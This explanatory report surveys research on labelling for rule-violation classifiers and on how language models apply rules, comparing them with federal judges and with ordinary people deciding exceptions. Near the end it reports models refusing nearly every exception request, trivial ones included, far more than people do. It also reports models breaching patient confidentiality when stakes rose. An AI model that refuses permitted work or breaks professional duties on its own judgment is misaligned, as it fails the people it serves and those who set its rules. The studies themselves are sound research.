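Two groups of 20 people rarely give identical answers even to identical questions, so these figures partly reflect chance. On an item that divides opinion evenly, chance alone would separate the two scores by about 12 points on average. The signed gap is more informative because chance differences in opposite directions largely cancel out over 2,000 items. It was under 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. In all four sets, the descriptive labels produced more violations.

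The researchers also tested each item separately, to see whether its two groups of labellers differed by more than chance would explain. They found significant differences on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to one item in twenty when no real difference exists, so the figure for comments is not evidence that the two groups judged any particular comment differently. Among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, 63% showed significant differences.

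The researchers picked items that arguably had at least one of the features. Most posts on a real forum clearly follow its rules, so the average gap there would probably be smaller, though the borderline posts are the ones people appeal.

Part of the gap could come from the if-then rule itself. If any one of three features is enough for a violation, a person who mistakenly says yes to each feature 5% of the time will produce a mistaken violation about 14% of the time. This cannot explain the whole gap, because people in the descriptive condition were also more likely to say that an individual feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features.

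### Why the answers differ

The normative labellers might have been more lenient because they had more information. "High skin exposure" could mean one thing at an office and another at a nightclub, and only people who had read the dress code knew the setting was an office or school. The researchers therefore ran a third condition, in which they told people the setting before asking the factual questions. For instance, they explained that the question was whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", or whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space.

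The gap remained. The extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and pets, and for comments it increased the share of items with significantly different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. The meal result also counts against the idea that the normative labellers were reading the code by its purpose, as Fuller's judge does with the sleeping passenger. Labellers who were told that school meals should be wholesome knew most of what the meal code is for, yet the answers barely changed.

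Another possibility is that people are reluctant to call something a "violation". The researchers reworded the normative question to ask about compliance and found no significant difference. They also varied whether people gave their verdict before or after answering the factual questions, because earlier research had found that jurors convicted less often if they first estimated how likely the defendant was to have committed the act. The order made no significant difference either. Both checks used only a sample of the items, so they could have missed a small effect.

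A labeller who has just answered "no violation" has an obvious motive to deny all three features, if only to look consistent. The lower feature counts in the normative condition may therefore reflect a wish to match the verdict more than a different view of the fried chicken. The order check suggests that people who know the code reach much the same verdict whichever question they answer first.

These checks do not address the study's lack of random assignment. The researchers released the conditions in batches, one after another, so different kinds of people might have taken part in each. They report that the gap remains after controlling for age and gender, which they knew for only some participants.

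### The cost of a wrong accusation

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people consider it more serious to report a violation wrongly than to get a descriptive fact wrong. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the pet code may lead to a tenant losing their home, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. People who think this way will want to be surer before they say that a rule has been broken.

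Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains how to turn such costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rule, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a missed violation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Calling the item a violation is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the item pass is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Calling a violation is the cheaper choice when

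(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a false positive is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 3/4. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false positive, which might be true of a death threat, the threshold falls to 1/10, and it can make sense to remove a comment that is probably harmless.

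This explains the lunch result. Suppose 13 of 20 people think the lunch probably breaks the code, and 9 of those 13 are more than 75% sure. If people use a threshold of 50% for a description and 75% for an accusation, they will produce 13 violations when describing the lunch and 9 when making an accusation, even though they see the tray the same way in both cases.

The researchers offer this as an interpretation and did not vary the stakes to test it. If it is right, the gap should shrink, or even reverse, when a missed violation is dangerous. The forum code covers threats and had one of the smaller gaps, which is consistent with this. But the gap for clothing was about as small, even though clothing violations endanger no one.

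It is also unclear whether the leniency was wise. The labellers were not responsible for schoolchildren or tenants, and their answers affected nobody. A school with a diabetic pupil might want the stricter reading of "high sugar content". Giving the benefit of the doubt is a relevant reason for leniency when the facts are uncertain, but how much to give depends on the consequences of a mistake, which an online worker paid by the task may not know.

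### What the trained models learned

The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of label, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. They tested all the classifiers on new items with normative labels. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives.

To show the size of the loss, the researchers damaged the normative training data until accuracy fell by the same amount, which took corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. In the comment set, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.12%, while keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.54%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, but the wording of the question to labellers seems to have mattered more here than the choice of model, on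 which engineers spend much of their effort.

The test counts the normative verdict as correct, so it shows that a model trained on descriptive labels poorly reproduces the judgements of people who know the rule. This should matter to a company only if it wants a model that reproduces those judgements.

The researchers argue that companies shouldn't choose factual labels as a way to avoid human prejudice. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation for the gap in judgements about meals and dogs, so removing the verdict from the labelling task in those cases adds strictness without removing a bias. They prefer collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias.

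Zewe extends the finding to criminal justice, suggesting that a model trained on descriptive data could lead to higher bail or longer sentences. This is a bigger step than it looks, because tools that predict reoffending typically learn from records of who was rearrested rather than from labellers' answers. Balagopalan and colleagues criticise one such tool for using rearrest as a biased stand-in for reoffending. That is a serious fault, but it is different from asking labellers the wrong question, and an experiment on lunches and dogs gives little evidence of its size or direction.

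### Could a higher threshold do the job?

If people in both conditions see the same things and differ only in how sure they want to be, a company might be able to keep its descriptive labels and raise the classifier's threshold, which would be much cheaper than collecting new labels.

Adjusting the threshold would work if the two kinds of label ranked items in the same order, because a threshold changes how many items the system flags but not how they are ranked. Suppose 14 of 20 people call a sleeping greyhound large, and 14 of 20 say the same of a mastiff that fills a doorway. When shown the pet code, people might excuse the greyhound but not the mastiff. A classifier that has learned only how often people call a dog large will give the two similar scores, so almost any threshold will treat them alike.

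The results give some reason to expect this sort of trouble. The signed gap was more than twice as large for some codes as for others, so one adjustment would not suit every rule. One of the 12 features did not follow the general pattern, so one adjustment might not work even within a single code. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the gap persists across a range of cut-offs, but they applied the same cut-off to both kinds of label. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would close if a company raised the cut-off for descriptive labels alone.

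The formula also requires p, the probability that the dog breaks the code, but a score of 0.75 from a descriptively trained classifier estimates the probability that a labeller would say the dog is large. That estimate may itself be inaccurate. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the formula is safe only if a model's probabilities are accurate and its data are representative and plentiful. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give scores too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the threshold for those classifiers by experiment.

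Such an experiment needs cases with known correct answers, so a company has to collect some normative labels. It might need only a few hundred to choose a threshold, rather than the many thousands it would take to train a model. The old labels are good enough if a higher threshold spares the items that people would spare, and the same few hundred normative labels would show whether it does.

A company that trains on normative labels can make the opposite mistake. If labellers have already given customers the benefit of the doubt, and the company also sets a high threshold to protect customers from false positives, the system may become more lenient than anyone intended.

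### Other questions to put to a labeller

Confusingly, "descriptive" has another meaning in research on labelling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish a descriptive paradigm, which invites annotators to give their own views, from a prescriptive paradigm, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. The descriptive paradigm suits a researcher surveying what people find hateful, while the prescriptive one suits a platform that needs a model to apply its content policy.

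Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and they agreed little (a kappa of 0.20). The second answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult, and agreed strongly (0.78). The third got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and agreed no better than the first (0.15). The detailed guidelines therefore produced the agreement, since asking people to apply a short definition did not increase it.

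Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of these paradigms are descriptive in their own sense, because whether a post is hate speech is a question about the post, and neither group had to say that anyone had broken a rule. The two distinctions can be combined:

| | By the labeller's own view | By a stated definition or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature there? | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? |
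| What is the verdict? | Would you remove this post? | Does this post break the forum's rule against hate speech? |

The two questions in the right-hand column differ only slightly. An annotator who works through a platform's guidelines can guess what will happen to a post that meets the criteria, and may already be giving its author the benefit of the doubt. Neither team compared the two questions directly, though a platform would find that comparison the most useful.

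Röttger and colleagues value disagreement under the prescriptive paradigm because it shows either that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need fixing. But high agreement is a limited goal, since 20 people who follow the same harsh instruction will agree perfectly. A company that wants both consistency and human leniency could write detailed guidelines and still ask annotators to judge whether a rule was violated.

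People can give different answers again when asked what to do with an item. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 5,130 Americans posts attacking various groups. Participants were fairly good at recognising the type of post. Of those who read an intolerant post, 52% chose "intolerant" as the best description, ahead of "uncivil", "civil" and "threatening". But when the target was LGBTQ people, only about 11% wanted the platform to remove an uncivil or intolerant post. When the post threatened to punch an LGBTQ person in the face, nearly 25% chose removal and another 27% chose to suspend the account.

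Participants in the experiment said what Facebook should do with the posts, not whether the posts broke a rule. Someone might think a post plainly breaks Facebook's rules and still want Facebook to leave it up, so the experiment doesn't replicate the gap between facts and violations. It does show how much information a yes-or-no label leaves out, because participants could also choose a warning label or reduced visibility. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found a similar reluctance to remove content, as 30% of its participants would never remove a comment from an online platform.

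People's factual ratings and their verdicts can still be linked. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the more strongly annotators thought a post should come down, the more toxic they rated it. Either judgement may influence the other. In both cases, a platform that asks only for toxicity ratings is probably also collecting some opinions about removal, in unknown proportions.

### Asking a language model instead

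ResNet-50 and ALBERT are small and old by current standards, and nobody appears to have directly repeated the labelling experiment, with people or with newer models. A platform that uses policy-as-prompt still has to choose which question to put in the prompt, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the choice matters.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested language models on 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The models were less likely to judge a rule broken when given the whole set than when given that rule alone. People also find more violations when given the narrower task, but the cause could be quite different, because a model that checks 57 rules at once may overlook some breaches.

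*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared models' descriptive and normative verdicts on scenarios about the equal treatment of groups. Qwen3-32B switched between "equal" and "non-equal" in 36% of scenarios, 21% in one direction and 15% in the other. GPT-5.5 switched in 66 of 150 hiring scenarios, always from "equal" to "non-equal". A model's answer to a factual question is therefore an unreliable guide to its answer to a normative one, and the direction of the difference varies by model and subject. These verdicts aren't about breaking rules, so they can't show whether models are more lenient when they judge violations.

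Balagopalan and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from their experiment: normative judgement is holistic, and people can't neatly split it into finding facts and applying a rule. The evidence on whether splitting a judgement helps language models is mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four models decide whether reference material supported an answer. On one dataset, a single overall judgement was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than checking the answer piece by piece. On another, checking piece by piece did at least as well. These results are only an analogy for normative judgement, because whether references support an answer is a factual matter.

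*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks moderation policies into single rules and records how they interact, including when one rule overrides another or shifts the threshold for applying it. Its annotators can mark a case as underdetermined if the evidence doesn't settle it. This approach is much better than treating any yes as a violation, and it can represent exceptions that the policy's writers foresaw. It would not by itself remove the strictness that Balagopalan and colleagues found in answers about single features, because that strictness enters before any rule combines the answers.

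### What better labels cost

The most direct remedy is to train on normative labels, which are not very expensive in this setting. Balagopalan and colleagues aimed to pay at least $12 an hour, with slightly more per task for normative labels because those took longer. They spent about $23,800 before tax on labels for all four codes and all three conditions, or roughly five cents for one person's answers about one item. That is about $2,000 for 20 normative judgements on each of 2,000 items.

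Labels would cost much more for decisions that need a doctor, a lawyer or an experienced benefits officer. It is also unclear whether these experts would show the same gap. Workers on Mechanical Turk may be more alike than members of the general public, and the researchers told Zewe that they wanted to repeat the study with experts. An expert who handles appeals all day might be more alert to the harm of a wrong accusation, or might have stopped noticing it. A separate question is whose labels a system should follow.

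A company that already has a large descriptive dataset could train a model on it first, then fine-tune the model (continue its training) on a small number of normative labels. The researchers proposed this but had not tried it. DiSorbo and colleagues have since fine-tuned language models on people's decisions about exceptions.

The cheapest step is to build a normative test set. With a few hundred real cases, judged by people who have read the policy, a company could measure how much stricter its system is than those people are, whatever data the system was trained on. This works equally well for a purchased classifier and a prompted language model. The company could also ask the annotators what harm each kind of error might do. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) had two annotators decide whether to remove each of 500 flagged sentences and asked what harm could follow from keeping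 it and from removing it. They gave the same answer on 85% of sentences, and their reasons would help anyone set c_FP and c_FN.

A buyer often can't tell what question the labellers answered. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice in systems that judge violations, but they could name only a few examples, including systems for construction-site dress codes and online exam proctoring, because companies disclose so little. The extent of the problem is therefore unknown. The researchers want developers to publish their labelling prompts, say whether the labels are descriptive or normative, and warn users when a model trained on factual labels may do badly at judging violations.

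Keeping the prompt's wording the same may not be enough to get consistent labels, because the layout of the task can also affect them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of the same task, labelling 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under the same definitions. Annotators who saw both options on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language marked 33.5%. Models trained on labels from different layouts made different predictions.

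This experiment also complicates the advice to match the training question to the eventual use. Models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. Perhaps the layouts mostly added noise, whereas asking about violations instead of facts shifts answers consistently in one direction, which a model can learn. Kern and colleagues conclude that developers should document how they designed the labelling task. For a refund classifier, this would mean publishing the order and layout of the questions and whether agents had the returns policy in front of them.

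## How literally language models apply rules

A company that puts its returns policy into a prompt, instead of training a classifier on labels, relies on a language model to interpret the policy and needs to know how strictly the model will do so. Legal scholars have asked whether language models are formalists. Several experiments seem to show that they are, but others have found models that apply rules leniently or make unauthorised exceptions. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments measure different things.

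### Two experiments on federal judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The material came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Each judge read one of four versions, in which the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed or disagreed with precedent. Precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that precedent would matter more than the defendant.

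Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it is "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

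This is a smaller criticism of GPT-4o than it sounds, because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made the defendant's characteristics legally irrelevant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned those characteristics, which suggests that the judges would not have defended this ground for leniency in public. Few companies would want refund software that favours likeable customers. The experiment varied only precedent and sympathy, so it can't show what GPT-4o would do if following a rule defeated the rule's purpose, as in Fuller's example of the sleeping passenger.

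The evidence on the human side of the comparison is also limited. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, and the precedent was weak, so a modest effect of precedent on judges could easily have gone unnoticed.

Posner and Saran nevertheless regard the judges' flexibility as a strength, because it lets them depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, since it decided nearly as students do and nobody thinks students are better judges. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes this argument with some amusement. It holds only if everything experience adds to a judge is an improvement, and experience could also teach judges to trust their first impression of a defendant.

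In the other experiment, reported in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which the main question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to imagine they sat in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others imagined they sat in South Dakota, where a standard instead selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. According to a French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

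Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, whereas the judges had reached it in 52% of cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, gives the scores of the other models:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
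| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

### What the judges' 52% contains

The judges' score of 52% shows that their decisions had little to do with the legal answer, but it doesn't show what they were based on. On a choice between two states, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A judge who always favoured full compensation for the victim could get a similar score, because the law would allow it in some cases and not in others. The 48-point gap between GPT-5 and the judges is therefore not a measure of how much human judgement GPT-5 lacks.

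Some of the 48% was plain error. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that the judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, suggests this happened because federal judges usually leave technical questions like this one to their clerks.

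Habit also influenced the judges' decisions. In their own summary of *Law Matters*, which Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. A judge who does this is applying a rule rigidly, but it is the wrong rule. The summary also reports some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, but none towards the more sympathetic party.

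The best sign of equity comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Klerman and Spamann (2021) say that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Those judges may have thought the cap was unjust to someone badly hurt in a crash. But bias towards plaintiffs would produce the same awards, so even these decisions are hard to classify without knowing the judges' reasons.

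Some of the "errors" may have been legitimate. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting every departure from the law as an error, but in a passage quoted on Hacker News they concede that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it grants. GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota cases therefore means that it always agreed with the researchers' reading of a flexible test. With only 61 decisions, the rate for federal judges in general could plausibly be between about 40% and 65%.

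GPT-4.1, one of the low-scoring models, followed the law about as often as the judges did, probably because it couldn't work out the doctrine rather than because it had a judge's sense of justice. Posner and Saran see the rise from the older models' scores to 100% as a move towards formalism, and they leave open whether that makes the models better or worse judges. The rise is at least as good evidence of growing competence. We can't tell whether a model would ever decline to follow the law until it can find the legal answer, and an experiment in which following the law does no obvious harm gives it little reason to decline.

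### Told to follow the law, or told to do justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing formalism itself, because their cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and a just outcome in the particular case. They ran six experiments with short written scenarios, covering about 50,000 decisions in total. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

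Unlike the people in Katz and Zamir's study, the language models did not balance law against justice. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

The result under the justice instruction counts against the claim that models are formalists, because a formalist would not drop the rule so readily. These models seem to have taken the instruction literally rather than the law, treating "follow the law" as an order to consider nothing else. A human judge given the same instruction would probably take it to include the ordinary ways in which law allows for fairness. For the shirt company, the sentence introducing the returns policy may therefore affect refunds as much as the policy does. "Decide whether this return complies" and "decide what would be fair to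 this customer" could lead to very different refund rates under identical terms.

Two remedies that changed people's decisions, having to give reasons and seeing precedents, had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the people in the dispute, or when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of deciding the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than the human decision-makers.

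Posner argued in his lecture that language models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, without the motives and institutional pressures behind it. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment shows how this could happen. The judges responded to the defendant's character but left it out of their opinions, so a model trained on such opinions would get plenty of material on precedent and none on sympathy. But if the models had learned only the official story, asking them to predict judges' behaviour should have made no difference. It led to some improvement, so they have apparently learned something about how judges really decide but don't use all of it when asked to decide as a judge.

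Katz and Zamir also found far less variability, or noise, in the models' decisions than in the people's. Consistency is usually good, since a litigant's fate should not depend on which judge hears the case, but it can also make a mistake affect more people. If one refund agent in ten misreads the damage clause, a tenth of customers suffer, and some of them get a better answer when they call again. A model that misreads the clause will probably misread it for everyone, and calling again won't help. Because a model's answers vary so little, thousands of them on one scenario show very precisely how it treats that scenario, but provide little evidence of how it would treat another.

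The makers of all three models have since replaced them. Results for one model also transfer poorly to another. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model has itself become "an exercise of legal judgment".

### One rule at a time, or all of them together

The same model can apply a rule strictly or leniently depending on what else is in the prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* gives the example of a user who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. An AI assistant answers that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, found that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violation when the prompt contained the whole set of rules it belongs to.

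The researchers tested whether judge models apply a rule differently when they see it alone or with other rules. They used six models, 500 conversations between people and AI systems, and 57 rules they had adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one condition, the model saw all the rules and had to give a verdict on each before an overall verdict. In the other, it saw each rule in a separate request. The researchers repeated every request five times. Depending on the model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift between the two conditions, and almost all the shifts were towards more lenient verdicts when the model saw the full set.

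Those percentages count rules and do not measure how far each verdict moved. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational", where a judge who sees only the rule may be too fussy. But all six models were also less likely to find a breach of a safety rule that forbids an AI system from pursuing objectives nobody gave it.

Forgetfulness is not a full explanation, because the models had to write down a verdict on every rule. They also combined those verdicts correctly. The researchers score a yes as 1, an unsure as ½ and a no as 0, and call a set of verdicts consistent if

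verdict on the whole set = the highest verdict on any single rule

If a model answers no to 56 rules and is unsure about one, it should be unsure about the whole set. Models almost always met this condition when the researchers used verdicts from the same response, but often failed it when the verdicts came from separate requests. The presence of the other rules must therefore have changed how the models judged each one.

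The failures became more common as the set of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that growth could come from small errors adding up, as they did across the three features of each labelling code. If a model that checks each rule separately wrongly finds a breach of any given rule 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find at least one false breach in about 4% of conversations with two rules and about 68% with 57. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency.

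It is not clear which verdict is right. Under the legal principle called the whole-text canon, a reader should interpret each provision in light of the whole document, and a rule on regulated advice may well mean something milder beside rules that require an assistant to be helpful. But a drafter who meant a prohibition to be absolute would not want the surrounding rules to soften it. The researchers collected no human verdicts on the conversations, so they measured whether verdicts were consistent, not whether they were too strict or too lenient.

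Requiring a verdict on each rule rather than an overall judgement made three of the models more consistent and two, including Claude Haiku 5.5, less consistent. Training the judge and rewriting the rules both helped, so the researchers infer that the models' reasoning and the way the rules were written are both partly at fault.

When building its system, the shirt company would have to choose between two designs. It could send the model separate requests about the deadline, the tags and the shirt's condition, and refuse the return if any answer is unfavourable, or it could put the whole policy in one request. If its model behaves like these six, the separate requests will produce more refusals, even though nobody at the company chose a stricter policy.

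### Written and unwritten exceptions

Much of the disagreement about whether models can handle exceptions comes from treating applying written exceptions and recognising unwritten ones as the same ability. If a returns policy lets customers return a shirt damaged in delivery, a model that accepts a shirt torn in delivery is applying a written exception. It has to recognise that the facts fit, but the drafter has already decided that such cases deserve different treatment, and even a strict formalist would accept the return. If the policy says only "original condition", nobody has made that decision, so the model must recognise that the rule gives a bad result in this case and conclude that it should not apply. The models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this with the torn shirt.

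An exception can also come from outside the rule being applied. The exception that saved Senator Hunter's late petition apparently came from an earlier court decision, not the statute. A refund model might similarly have learned in training that consumer law gives rights to people who receive faulty goods, although the company's policy never mentions those rights.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested exceptions written into the rule. They wrote 12 criteria, in Korean and English, for how a helper should behave when giving a client emotional support, and used language models to judge conversations against them. One criterion required the helper to ask about the client's situation before giving any advice, unless the client had asked for advice.

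In 36 of their test cases, the client expressed the exceptional situation only indirectly. A client might say, for instance, "I keep wondering what you'd do in my place." Read literally, this is not a request for advice, so a helper who answers with advice has broken the criterion. The person who wrote the criterion would presumably have wanted it to count as a request. Across six low-cost models, the share of verdicts that matched the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%:

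| Model | Literal verdicts, Korean criteria | Literal verdicts, English criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 43% | 47% |

The difference between models is the most informative part of this result. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 nano read the rules literally almost every time, while the two Gemini models did so about half the time. The rates themselves are less reliable, because there were only 36 cases and Claude drafted all the criteria and test cases, including the labels for the intended reading, which no human had reviewed before the experiment. People might also have disagreed about some of these clients. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may not hold for a system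 that reasons through a case before deciding.

Han and Kim also tested whether the form of an exception affects the verdict. They wrote each one in two ways with the same meaning, as a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and as a separate exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). The six models gave different verdicts on the two versions in 14.9% of cases with Korean criteria and 11.0% with English ones. Whichever reading is correct, at least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that did use reasoning, changed its verdict in at most 2.2% of the constructed cases.

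Some apparent strictness in such tests is a mistake. One Korean criterion said, in effect, that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but marked the criterion as violated because it had misread the double negative. Anyone who saw only the verdict might attribute it to rigidity, but telling the model to be more lenient would not correct the misreading.

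Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested language models on exceptions found in professional rules but not in the prompt. They built 107 scenarios from 24 codes and regulations on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Most scenarios tested an ordinary professional duty, while 24 tested a documented exception. Medical guidance, for example, allows a doctor to withhold information from a patient when disclosing it would cause serious harm. The prompt stated none of these rules, so the models had to know them already or reach the same answer by other means.

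The models applied documented professional exceptions very reliably. Across 12 models, only 3.5% of the relevant responses stuck to the default rule when an exception applied, and 1.3% claimed an exception whose conditions the case did not meet. These figures are impressive beside the literal readings in the Korean study, but professional exceptions are well known and discussed at length in the text that models learn from, unlike the unspoken habits of returns agents. The models were also less reliable at citing the right professional framework, which only 46.1% of labelled responses did across all the scenarios.

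The evidence for the low error rates is also limited. The exception scenarios came from a handful of templates, and leaving out a single template could change whether the models did worse or slightly better on exceptions than on ordinary duties. Three of the 12 tested models scored all the answers, including their own, and their scores agreed only moderately. No professional checked the scenarios or the answer key.

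In a second experiment in *ContextAdapt*, the models' behaviour was closer to applying unwritten exceptions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi raised or lowered the stakes of a scenario without crossing any documented threshold, so the professional duty stayed the same. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, the correct course was always to keep the patient's secret, but 10 of the 12 models did so less often when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B kept the secret in 92.5% of low-stakes cases and 30.0% of high-stakes ones. With the duty to be honest with patients, models did worse when the stakes were low. Llama 3.1 70B met that duty every time when the missing information was serious, but only 8.8% of the time when it was minor.

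A formalist would have decided both versions the same way. These models allowed exceptions when following the rule might cause serious harm or when breaking it seemed trivial, much as a police officer excuses a driver who is rushing to hospital or going two miles per hour over the limit. Their decisions were wrong under the professional codes, and a patient whose secret was revealed would have good reason to complain. People weigh the consequences when they make a sensible exception, but they also have to know which rules allow exceptions.

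Differences in the instructions may explain some of the contrast with Katz and Zamir's results. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told each model that it was the professional making the decision, and let it consider any facts and obligations it judged relevant. In the condition that produced the most legalistic decisions, Katz and Zamir told their models to follow the law. A company that pastes its returns policy into a prompt and asks whether a return complies is instructing the model much more as Katz and Zamir did.

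## Training a model on people's decisions about exceptions

Rewording the prompt may only replace one extreme with another. A shop probably wants a model that makes roughly the same exceptions as its good agents, and the most direct way to get one is to train it on decisions like theirs. DiSorbo and colleagues tried this in the study that includes the torn shirt example. The March 2026 version of their paper covers thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

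The study uses ten scenarios, each with a policy, a case that the policy's wording excludes, and a yes-or-no question. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10. In another, a pizza chain delivers only within 10 miles. Every scenario has six versions, which differ in how badly the case breaks the policy or how good the excuse is. The price of the flour, for example, ranges from $10.01 to $25. In another scenario, an airline customer wants to change an unchangeable ticket to say goodbye to their father, who is going on holiday in one version and into a hospice in another.

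In December 2024 the researchers recruited 303 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person answered one randomly chosen version of each of the ten scenarios and explained every answer, so about 50 people answered each version. Each model answered every version between 5 and 1,000 times, depending mainly on cost. The researchers compared refusal rates, the share of requests for an exception that people or a model turned down.

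### Refusals that depend on severity

Most people (92.3%) would buy the flour at $10.01. One of them wrote, "It's the spirit of the request, not the letter." Most would also give immediate food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit (79.1%) and run a red light on an otherwise empty road to help someone who had fainted (83.3%). A smaller majority (59.6%) would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery zone, but 90.6% refused to deliver one 15 miles outside it. The models refused nearly everything, whether the violation was trivial or serious.

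GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, refused more often than people did in all 60 versions, by an average of 45.3 percentage points. Since it refused almost every request, people must have refused roughly half. Simply making the models more lenient would therefore not be enough to match human practice, because a model that granted every request would be about as far from it as one that refused them all.

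Calibrating a system to human decisions, or adjusting it until its decisions match people's, therefore means matching how people's refusals change with the severity of the case. DiSorbo and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average absolute difference between the model's refusal rate and people's across the versions.

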